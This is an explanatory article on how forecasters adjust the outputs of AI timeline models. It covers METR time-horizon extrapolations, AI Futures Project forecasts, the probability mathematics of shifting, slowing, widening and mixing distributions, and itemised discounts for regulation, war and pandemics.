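# Judgmental adjustments to the outputs of AI timeline models

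## What timeline models produce and where judgment enters

An AI timeline model is a calculation that estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Its builder supplies measurements and guesses, such as how fast AI systems have been improving and how much computing power companies will buy. The model's output is a date or, more often, a range of dates with probabilities. Builders seldom adopt this output unchanged. They adjust it, usually to later dates, and publish the result as their all-things-considered forecast, meaning what they believe after accounting for everything else they know.

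A judgmental adjustment is any change to a model's inputs or outputs that comes from somebody's judgment and not from the model's own rules. A haircut is an adjustment that makes the forecast date later or lowers the probability of arrival by a given year. A fudge factor is an adjustment, in either direction, whose size has no stated derivation. Many of the published examples come from a few small organisations: the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*; METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do; the research group Epoch AI; and the forecasting company FutureSearch.

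### From a trend to a date

Several recent timeline models extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR measures how long people take on a set of software and research tasks, runs each AI system about eight times on every task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

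In *Timelines Forecast*, the research behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started from a system that could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time in March 2025. After weighing several METR trends, they settled on a task length that doubles every 4.5 months. They then had to judge how long the tasks must be for a system to count as a "superhuman coder". Lifland chose ten years of work. Lifland estimated that hard coding projects take about six months, but set the threshold much higher because test tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed were not the best in the field. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes a little over 16 doublings, or about six years, which gives a date of spring 2031. Jurkovic thought a month and a half of work would be enough, which takes ten doublings and gives a date of late 2028. Both forecasters used the same data and trend,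 so the difference of more than two years comes entirely from the threshold.

The shape of the trend matters as much. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, Lifland's sixteen doublings take about three years instead of six. Lifland gave this accelerating ("superexponential") growth a 45% chance, steady doubling 45%, and a slowing trend 10%. The full model also added about four months for making the coder cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better systems in-house than they release, and included AI speeding up AI research along the way.

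These inputs are uncertain, so the modeller gives each one a range. Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from each range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The dates together form the model's probability distribution.

Later models keep this basic structure but change its components. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds slower growth in computing power and a more careful account of AI-assisted research, and has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa thought that was too many and built a model with eight, presented in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa's model drops the time horizon and instead tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. In the median run, that share reaches 99% in late 2032.

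### Reading the distribution

A percentile is the date by which a given share of the runs have reached the milestone. The median is the 50th percentile, so half the runs reach the milestone by then and the rest reach it later or never. The mode is the most likely year. An 80% range goes from the 10th percentile to the 90th. In May 2025 Lifland published all of these for two superhuman-coder models, before and after a round of corrections. One is the time-horizon model above. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI reaches a top score on a test of AI research tasks and adds months for each difficulty that separates the test from real work.

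| Lifland's model output | Modal year | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizon, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

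The distribution in the bottom row has a long right tail: the 10th percentile is four years before the median, and the 90th percentile is 65 years after it. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that growth in computing power and research staff slows in later years, so a run that doesn't reach the milestone early can take a very long time to reach it, and the uncertainty spreads over more and more years. The tail also makes the median two or three years later than the mode.

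If a forecaster takes a fifth of the probability off every year before 2050 and puts it after 2050, the median moves later but the mode stays the same, so anyone who quotes only the mode will miss the change. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the group's old modal year with the new model's date "with median parameters". That date comes from running the model once with every input at its middle value, and it can differ a good deal from the median of all the runs. Some of the delay in the headlines therefore came from comparing different statistics.

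### What counts as arrival

Four milestones recur in these forecasts.

- Superhuman coder (SC), the *AI 2027* milestone: AI that does the coding work of the best engineers at an AI company, faster and more cheaply. As Lifland and Jurkovic define it, 5% of the company's computing budget would run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.
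- Automated Coder (AC): AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. It demands less speed and cheapness than SC, and the AI Futures Project adopted it as its main coding milestone in December 2025.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Beyond coding, this takes "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
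- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Model's working test is whether the system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

All of these are capability milestones. Even the TED-AI test concerns what a system could do if dropped into today's economy, not whether anyone would let it. An economic-effect milestone, such as a share of world output or of jobs replaced, also requires customers, reliable performance and legal permission. The gap between the two can be large. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for all occupations being fully automatable. Part of that 69-year gap must come from the wording, since the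 same survey showed very large framing effects elsewhere. But some gap is justified. METR (2026) warns, in a note on the limits of time horizons, that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean a company can hand over tasks of that length. Some work needs success rates above 98% before automation is worthwhile, and doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation.

The two kinds of milestone call for different adjustments. Slow procurement, liability rules and professional licensing are good reasons to forecast later dates for growth in AI's share of the economy. They barely affect the date for Automated Coder, because an AI company can use its own model as soon as training ends. A shortage of computing power for experiments directly affects the date for SAR. Economic measures do not always give late dates. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of frontier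 AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this some weight but acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

### Four places for judgment

A modeller's choice of method determines much of the forecast before the model produces any number. Epoch AI reviewed an older, now outdated generation of forecasts of transformative or general AI and found medians that differed by centuries. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which compares the computation needed to train an AI with the computation in brains and in evolution, gave 2052. Tom Davidson's model, which treats past AI research as a run of failed trials, gave a date after 2100. A model that counted the scientific insights still missing gave a date after 3000.

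Choosing a measure of progress is part of the same choice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Fitting a straight line through the doublings assumes that equal multiples mean equal progress, which is untrue for part of the range. The measure is also nearing its upper limit. METR (2026) noted in January that its updated suite had relatively few tasks the latest systems could not do, and by November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) described those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

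Most of the guessing happens in choosing the inputs. The AI Futures Project calls many of its own "intuitive guesses"; Kwa's were "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and from asking around. Even a measured input involves a choice. METR's doubling time is about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days from 2023 on, and the modeler has to decide which period better resembles the future. Sensitivity analysis tests how much such choices matter by changing one input at a time and seeing how far the output moves. Kwa found that a single input of the AI Futures Model, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, could shift the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kwa's own model, only two of the eight inputs moved the date much.

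Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Better data on it would help, but measuring it requires asking some engineers to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that so many developers declined to do so that its new experiment probably understated the speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose a figure of 2 times for the summer of 2026. The evidence ranged from 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a floor, to 4 times in a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic.

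Adjustments to a model's output are the most visible, because a forecaster can publish the number before and after. Lifland did this in December 2025 when he moved the model's median for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gives FutureSearch's rationale for this kind of adjustment, which is that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

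A forecaster with several models also has to weight them. Epoch AI asked its staff how far they trusted each model in its review. One respondent gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.42. Its average weight was 0.50, but the combined median was 2089, 37 years later than the biological anchors median, because the other models had heavy tails. Epoch AI cautioned that the method of averaging mattered even more than the weights. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project did something similar on a smaller scale, combining three ways of estimating when Automated Coder would arrive (time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue) with weights that each author set. The three gave nearly the same date, so the weights hardly mattered, and the agreement made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs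 for all three and, as they acknowledged, may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing.

### Three reasons to adjust

A forecaster may adjust a model's output because the model could be wrong. For example, the code for the *AI 2027* models contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to superhuman coding. Lifland and Jurkovic later estimated that it shifted the median by about nine months. No one could have adjusted for that specific error in April 2025, but a general allowance for mistakes would have covered it. Models can also underestimate AI progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the most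 aggressive of their model distributions had given that under a 4% chance. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and routinely lengthening the model's timelines would have taken them further from that view.

A model may also leave out a technical factor that its builder knows about. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. If good data turn out to be scarce, the true date will be later than the model's. The model also omits the automation of chip design and production, which would speed up the later stages. Such omissions can lead a forecaster to adjust different dates in opposite directions. In January 2026, Lifland's all-things-considered median was about a year and a half later than the model's for Automated Coder and about a year and a half earlier for TED-AI. Judgment does not inherently favor late dates. In Epoch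 AI's review, the forecasts that used no explicit model had a combined median of 2045, more than four decades earlier than the combined median of the models.

The remaining reason for adjusting a model's output is that law, war or recession may interrupt progress, so a model can be right about the technology and still give the wrong date. Lifland and Jurkovic stated that their model outputs assumed no catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no serious supply disruption; their all-things-considered figures then allowed for geopolitics and the economy. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so even its adjusted figures leave out such interruptions. The group admitted that it had been unclear on this before, with some authors already assuming no slowdown. "All-things-considered" can therefore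 cover different things in two forecasts from the same people. Kwa states the condition explicitly, expecting superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed".

It is useful to keep these reasons separate because different evidence bears on each. Adjustments for wars and recessions can draw on base rates, meaning how often such events happened in comparable past periods. A missing technical factor can be added to the model and its effect calculated. For errors nobody has found yet, the main evidence is the short track record of earlier models. If a forecaster simply adds two years "for everything", no one can tell whether one year or five would have been better, or whether the number reflects anything beyond the forecaster's own preference.

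## What a discount says in probability terms

A forecaster can discount a model's dates by adding two years to them, slowing the model's pace, widening its range or mixing its forecast with a different one. These methods have very different effects on early and late dates. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a model gives some milestone a 10% chance of arriving within one year, 50% within four years and 90% within sixteen, and that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. F(t) is the model's probability of arrival by date t, and P(t) is the forecaster's probability after adjusting.

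### Four forms of adjustment

Shifting the date moves the whole distribution by s years:

P(t) = F(t − s)

With s = 2, the median moves from 2031 to 2033 and the 90th percentile from 2043 to 2045. The chance of arrival before 2029 falls to zero, although a forecaster who adds two years probably doesn't think arrival in 2028 is impossible.

Slowing the pace divides the remaining time by a speed ratio, r. If t₀ is the date of the original forecast, an event that the model expects at date T moves to t₀ + (T − t₀)/r. In probabilities:

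P(t) = F(t₀ + r(t − t₀))

With r = 2/3, every wait becomes 1.5 times as long. The median is 2033, as with the two-year shift, but the 10th percentile is now mid-2028 and the 90th is 2051. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project applied this method to its *AI 2027* scenario, which dates from about April 2025 and has Automated Coder (AC) arriving 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. The group judged that real progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace. Dividing 1.75 by 0.75 gives 2.33 years, or mid-2027, and a ratio of 60% gives early 2028. The division has to cover the whole period from the date the forecast was made. Dividing only the four and a half months that remained until 2027 would give February 2027, because it ignores the delay that had already built up.

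Widening keeps the median and stretches the distribution on both sides. If w is the model's wait at some percentile and M is its median wait, then for some k greater than 1:

new wait = M × (w/M)^k

With k = 1.5, the 10th percentile wait falls from one year to six months and the 90th rises from 16 years to 32. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues for wide distributions because well-informed people still disagree about timelines, and a narrow range requires near-certainty that the people who disagree with you are not seeing things more clearly. His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of three to 100 years. He suggests that a reasonable approach would be to combine the 2023 forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, which overlap a lot despite very different medians. The width would then come from other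 people's forecasts rather than the forecaster's own judgment, although someone still has to choose the experts. Ord also warns that uncertainty does not justify believing whichever credible date one likes.

Mixing combines the model with another forecast:

P(t) = (1 − m)F(t) + mG(t)

Here m is the chance that the model is wrong, and G is the implied alternative, meaning the forecast that applies in that case. Suppose m is 20% and the alternative gives the milestone no chance by 2028, 10% by 2031 and 40% by 2043. The model's 50% probability for 2031 then becomes 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

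| Forecast | By start of 2028 | By start of 2031 | By start of 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Shifted by two years | 0% | 26% | 88% |
| Slowed to two-thirds pace | 5% | 35% | 82% |
| Widened, k = 1.5 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Mixed, m = 20% | 8% | 42% | 80% |

Slowing, widening and mixing all lower the 2043 figure to about 80%, but they put the chance of arrival within a year at 5%, 20% and 8% respectively. So a forecaster who announces only "80% by 2043, not 90%" hasn't specified whether the near-term chance rises or falls, and that chance matters more to anyone planning for early arrival.

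### Where the mixture formula comes from

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the reasoning behind mixing for a different problem, the safety of particle physics experiments. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | unsound) × P(unsound)

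If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The same formula applies to timelines, but the direction of the correction is less obvious. Doubt about a model raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher, and likewise lowers an estimate close to certainty. Ord and colleagues say the correction could go either way for estimates in between, which include a timeline model's median, the date by which the model gives a 50% probability of arrival. If m, the probability that the model is flawed, is one in a thousand, the correction barely changes a 50% forecast.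 But a timeline model built on educated guesses should have a much larger m, perhaps tens of percent, and then the result depends heavily on G, the estimate used if the model is flawed.

To estimate m, Ord and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. A forecaster might be 90% confident that AI ability will keep rising predictably with computing power and better algorithms, 85% confident in the particular model given that theory, and 98% confident in the code. The probability of soundness is then about 75%, so m is about 25%.

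A model can be adequate without being correct. Newtonian mechanics is false but good enough for most engineering. So m depends on the question, since a trend in time horizons might be adequate for predicting next year's AI systems but inadequate for 2035. The value of m should also fall as people test the model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said he took a smaller discount in August 2026 than in 2025 because the newer model had been tested more and was less likely to contain simple bugs or conceptual mistakes.

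G is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues call the probability of disaster if the argument fails the most difficult term to estimate, even though they needed only one number for it. A timeline forecaster needs an alternative probability for every date.

### Working backwards from a published discount

In the same August update, Brendan Halstead, also of the AI Futures Project, published a discount with enough numbers to work backwards. The model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and "nearly 90%" by January 2035. Halstead felt that this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, without stating m or G. Rearranging the mixture formula gives:

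G = F − (F − P)/m

If "nearly 90%" counts as 90%, both cuts are ten percentage points, and so:

G(2030) = 0.7 − 0.1/m

G(2035) = 0.9 − 0.1/m

With m = 0.25, the term 0.1/m is 0.4, and the alternative gives 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. A smaller m requires a more pessimistic alternative to produce the same cut. Since G(2030) can't be negative, 0.1/m can't exceed 0.7, so the smallest possible m is 1/7, or about 14%. At that value the alternative gives 0% by 2030 and 20% by 2035. If m = 1, Halstead discards the model entirely and the alternative is the published forecast.

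| Chance the model is wrong (m) | Alternative: AC by January 2030 | Alternative: AC by January 2035 | Alternative: AC by 2035 if not here by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1/4 | 30% | 50% | 29% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 50% |

Every row produces the same two published numbers from very different beliefs. Somebody with m = 1/7 thinks the model is probably right and that AC before 2030 is impossible if it is wrong. Somebody with m = 1/2 gives the model a 50% chance of being right, and AC before 2030 a 50% chance if it is wrong. A code audit should matter a lot to a forecaster whose m mostly reflects fear of bugs, while a study of data shortages would bear on G. A discount stated alone doesn't reveal m or G, so a critic can't tell which to dispute.

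Rounding makes the reconstruction even less certain. If the model's unrounded figure for 2035 was 88%, the alternative gives 56% by that date instead of 50% at m = 1/4, and 32% instead of 20% at m = 1/7. The opening chart of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) narrows the possibilities a little, because it puts Halstead's adjusted 90th percentile at January 2050. With m = 1/4, the alternative must then give AC a 60% to 90% chance by 2050, so it can't be a forecast in which AC is nearly impossible.

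Halstead gave two reasons for an earlier date. Early tests suggested that the AI model Opus 5 already matched expert humans in research taste on some tasks, and the timeline model's inputs predated a rise in Halstead's expectations for AI investment. Halstead also gave two reasons for a later date, which were "unknown unknowns" and a possible bottleneck in AI systems' judgment and alignment, though Halstead thought the trend might already reflect that bottleneck. Halstead didn't attach a number to any of these reasons, so they don't explain why the adjustment was ten points rather than five or twenty. For the later step from AC to TED-AI, by contrast, Halstead specified both the alternative and its weight, giving a 25% chance that some unmodelled bottleneck imposes a six-month minimum.

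The AI Futures Project also publishes weights when it combines its own methods. For one August forecast of AC, it put 49.9% of the weight on the coding-uplift method, which gave a median of October 2027 and an 80% range of November 2026 to May 2031. Readers who distrust surveys of coding uplift can see roughly how much of the forecast depends on them. Readers can also spot oddities in forecasts published in this detail. One asked why Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was a month later than his median for TED-AI, even though TED-AI should come second.

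### The direction of unknown unknowns

Halstead wrote that unknown unknowns "should shift the median later", and Lifland has had the same instinct. In the mixture formula, F is 50% at the model's median, so P falls below 50% there only if G does. Unknown unknowns therefore delay the median only if the forecaster thinks the milestone has less than a 50% chance of arriving by that date if the model is wrong. Uncertainty alone isn't enough; in the invented example, widening the distribution doubles the average wait, from about seven years to about fifteen, but leaves the median at four.

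The best argument for later dates is that more steps can fail than can be skipped. Suppose that AC needs four separate capabilities, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2030. The chance that all four will be ready is 41%. If the modeller has overlooked a fifth such capability, the true figure is 33%, and no overlooked requirement could have raised it. Cotra made a version of this argument in *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), a dialogue with the other two forecasters. She argued that when the question is whether something will take four years or longer, doubt about any one point makes "longer" more likely, because there is little room for it to shorten the estimate. The doubtful points included AI's weakness at learning from a few examples and its erratic behaviour on unusual inputs.

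Another participant asked why the same wouldn't hold for twenty years. Cotra replied that believing so wouldn't be insane, but that there are many more examples of big, difficult societal changes over twenty years than over four. This reply gives a better basis for the direction of the adjustment because it draws on the record of how long large changes take, but it also means the argument is weaker when the model's date is further away.

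The best argument against a discount is that the trend already reflects past obstacles. METR calculated its doubling times from years in which researchers hit dead ends, waited for chips and shipped bugs, so a forecaster who discounts for the usual obstacles counts them twice. Only worse obstacles than in the past would justify a later forecast, and better discoveries than in the past would justify an earlier one. There may also be more than one route to a milestone. If either of two independent routes would be enough and each has a 50% chance of succeeding by 2030, the chance of reaching the milestone by then is 75%, whereas a modeller who had noticed only one route would have said 50%.

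Missing factors sometimes make things happen faster or bigger. Ord and colleagues describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers had neglected the reactions of lithium-7. Other missing factors make no difference. Erdil, in *AI Timelines*, recalled finding that an upper bound on the computation needed for AI lacked a correction for the fact that only a species that has evolved intelligence can ask the question, but the correction turned out not to matter once it was worked through.

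Which argument is stronger depends on the kind of model. The "benchmarks and gaps" model adds months for each listed difficulty, so a difficulty missing from the list can only make the true date later. A forecaster can therefore reasonably apply a discount towards later dates without knowing what was missed. With a model that extrapolates a measured trend, the forecaster needs a specific reason to expect the trend to slow. The direction of the adjustment is clearer near the ends of any distribution, as it was for the one-in-a-billion catastrophe, so Halstead's cut for 2035 is easier to defend than the cut for 2030. The same logic suggests raising the very low probabilities that a model gives to the next few months, which forecasters who apply discounts seldom do.

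### Five tests of discipline

An honest adjustment can still reflect only a preference for a different answer. Five tests help distinguish a disciplined adjustment from tuning.

1. The forecaster records the size and reason in advance, preferably before seeing the model's output. Otherwise the adjustment can grow or shrink until the answer looks right. Ord and colleagues call this expectation bias, the tendency to reach the desired answer instead of the correct one, and consider it a particular danger where every available model is known to be incomplete. Halstead's cut fails this test, since it was a reaction to figures that felt too confident. A strange output is a fair clue that something is wrong, but it is a better reason to look for the fault than to pick a new number. Inputs need the same care. Lifland looked at results from a simplified coding-uplift model before setting his own uplift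 inputs, an exception that the AI Futures Project disclosed.

2. The size has a source. For the chance of a flawed argument, Ord and colleagues used an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that top journals do. They also used hospital records, in which about 1–2% of drug administrations contain a dosing error. Neither is a close match for a physics calculation, but a critic can challenge the comparison and propose a better one. For timeline models, the natural equivalent is the rate of serious mistakes in earlier versions.

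3. Some observation would change it. A forecaster who expects a shortage of training data could name the benchmark result or training method that would show the shortage isn't happening. If nothing could alter the adjustment, it reflects the forecaster's temperament more than the world.

4. It goes away once the model includes the factor. Keeping it would count the same effect twice. Kokotajlo described the right procedure in *AI Timelines*. While Cotra's model was the only one available, he made a "scrappy guess" at how much AI would speed up AI research before the milestone. When Tom Davidson published a model that calculated the effect, Kokotajlo mostly used that instead.

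5. The forecaster is equally ready to adjust either way. Someone who hunts for mistakes only when a model gives an early date will mostly find mistakes that make it too early, and will come to believe that models always need lengthening. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) carries the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. Equal readiness doesn't require equal numbers of adjustments, because the evidence may really point one way for a long time.

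### Why one arrival date is a weak test

The date AC arrives will reveal very little about whether Halstead was right to discount. If it arrives before 2030, which the model gave a 70% chance and Halstead 60%, the odds shift by seven to six in the model's favour, so someone who began with no preference between the two forecasts would end up 54% confident in the model. Arrival between 2030 and 2035 would be no evidence either way, because both forecasts put 20% on those five years. Arrival after 2035 would favour the discount by only two to one. It would take roughly 135 independent yes-or-no questions, each with the same gap of 70% against 60%, before the record typically favoured the better forecaster by 20 to one.

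A timeline model can be checked against shorter-range questions, which are more numerous and have answers sooner. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking models of catastrophes against smaller, more common accidents. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. A discount based on this ratio is tied to evidence and can be updated, but it still involves judgment, including about how to summarize the predictions. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58–66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. Under the slowing formula, 65% puts AC in December 2027 and 84% puts it around the start of May that year. The predictions also concern the same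 few companies and the same supply of chips, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests.

A forecaster can also choose questions on which the competing forecasts differ sharply. For example, the model had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up of November 2026. If a forecaster started with m, the probability that the model is wrong, at 25% and with an alternative that gave this result a 20% chance, seeing it happen would raise m to more than 60%. That is a far larger change than any arrival date for AC could produce in the comparison above. The result would also count against any alternative that predicted slower progress than the model.

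Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the model runs that matched the observation. Those runs gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the date later, because that estimate implied slower growth in the speed-up than most of the runs that matched only the November observation. With this method, the evidence determines the size of the adjustment. However, the surviving runs are ones that the model's builders had thought improbable. The builders couldn't establish why the model had been wrong, and filtering can't correct a fault that all the runs share.

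Short-range questions can't test every discount, either. A forecaster who discounts the model's output because they expect training data to run out in 2029 may make the same predictions as the model for earlier years. Questions about 2027 can test that discount only if the forecaster names an earlier sign of the shortage, such as a falling return from each new batch of training data.

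## Itemised discounts for regulation, war and other disruption

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates disruptions such as wars, laws and recessions separately, whereas forecasters who allow for them usually use a single number. Ari Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with several high finishes in forecasting tournaments. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at 0.4%, in a paper written for an essay contest whose judges put it at anywhere from 10% to 45%.

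"Transformative AGI" meant AI that can quickly learn nearly every economically valuable task and do it for roughly what a human costs, which they took to be $25 an hour, or less. The AI also had to be in large-scale use by 2043, which they thought required robots, chips and power plants as well as software. They listed ten conditions that had to be met and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

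### Ten steps to 0.4%

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | not an issue |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electric power | 46% | 99% |
| All technical steps | 1.1% | 57% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 90% |
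| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| All disruption items | 38% | 72% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

The subtotals for 2043 come from multiplying each group separately:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 1.1%

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 38%

The technical steps divide the probability by 94, and the disruption items divide it by a further 2.7. With no disruption, the forecast would still be only 1.1%, so it is low mainly because of the technical steps. The disruption items matter much more to someone who rejects the technical estimates. If a model gives 90% by 2043, applying the five disruption items would reduce that to 34%.

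A good part of the technical half is now out of date. The paper used the human brain as its best guide to how much computation an AGI needs, and estimated that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. At that rate, an hour of human-level work would have cost roughly $2.5 million. The paper allowed that the true requirement might be 10,000 times smaller, which would still mean $250 an hour. Many engineers now pay less than that for a month of a coding agent, so the 16% estimate was far too low, at least for software work.

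The 40% for fast learning has held up in some fields and not in others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that many skills require slow feedback from the real world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that a "growing chasm" separates these from open-ended tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI would speed up its own development much before it became transformative, whereas the AI Futures Project estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up of AI progress for November 2026. The figures for robots and for chips and power are less obviously out of date, but they have little relevance to milestones such as Automated Coder (AC), which needs no robots.

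### Where the disruption figures come from

The forecast assigns a 30% chance that regulation will block transformative AGI. The paper describes this number as a guess and gives no base rate for it, only precedents, including nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s, and consumer genetic testing in the United States from 2013 to 2017. These interruptions range from four years to half a century. The precedents are all technologies that were restrained, and a base rate would also need a count of those that were not. Planners of construction projects can correct their estimates using records of past overruns, but the paper contains no comparable record for regulation.

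The 10% for delay caused by AI itself has no precedent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined an early, expensive AGI warning people that going further would be dangerous. The warning would presumably work by persuading governments or companies to slow down, so this item is hard to separate from the one above.

The discount for war has the most evidence behind it. Six superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given a median of 14% for a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years, which at a constant rate becomes 36% over fifteen years. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043. The paper leans towards lower numbers, about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but settles on 40% for any severe war because a country close to AGI would alarm its rivals. It estimates that three-quarters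 of such wars would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, which makes the chance of such a delay 30%.

The longer historical record suggests something similar for great-power wars, with wide uncertainty. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimated an average of one or two very big wars a century, which implies an 18–33% chance over twenty years. The peace since 1945 is only weak evidence that the rate has fallen. Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, notes that Braumoeller's constant-risk model gave a 21% chance of going this long without a major war, though Clare also thinks nuclear weapons and trade have made such wars less attractive. Braumoeller also estimated that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to combatants as the First World War, according to the Mershon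 Center at Ohio State University.

However, a war's death toll is a poor guide to its effect on chip supplies. In 2023 TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made all of the most advanced AI chips, and the authors argued that even a quick, bloodless invasion of Taiwan would stop most of that output from reaching AI companies. They expected a delay of several years, based on how long other factories would need to take over the designs rather than on any earlier war.

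For natural pandemics, they used a study of past epidemics that implies a 1% annual risk of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza, or 18% over twenty years. They cut this to 5% by assuming that most such pandemics would be too mild, too late or too well handled to do lasting harm to the schedule. They assigned another 5% to engineered pandemics, relying on expert opinion because there are no past cases to count. The nearest precedent is COVID-19, which killed about a tenth as large a share of humanity as the 1918 pandemic. It disrupted chip supply chains for years, but AI systems kept improving throughout.

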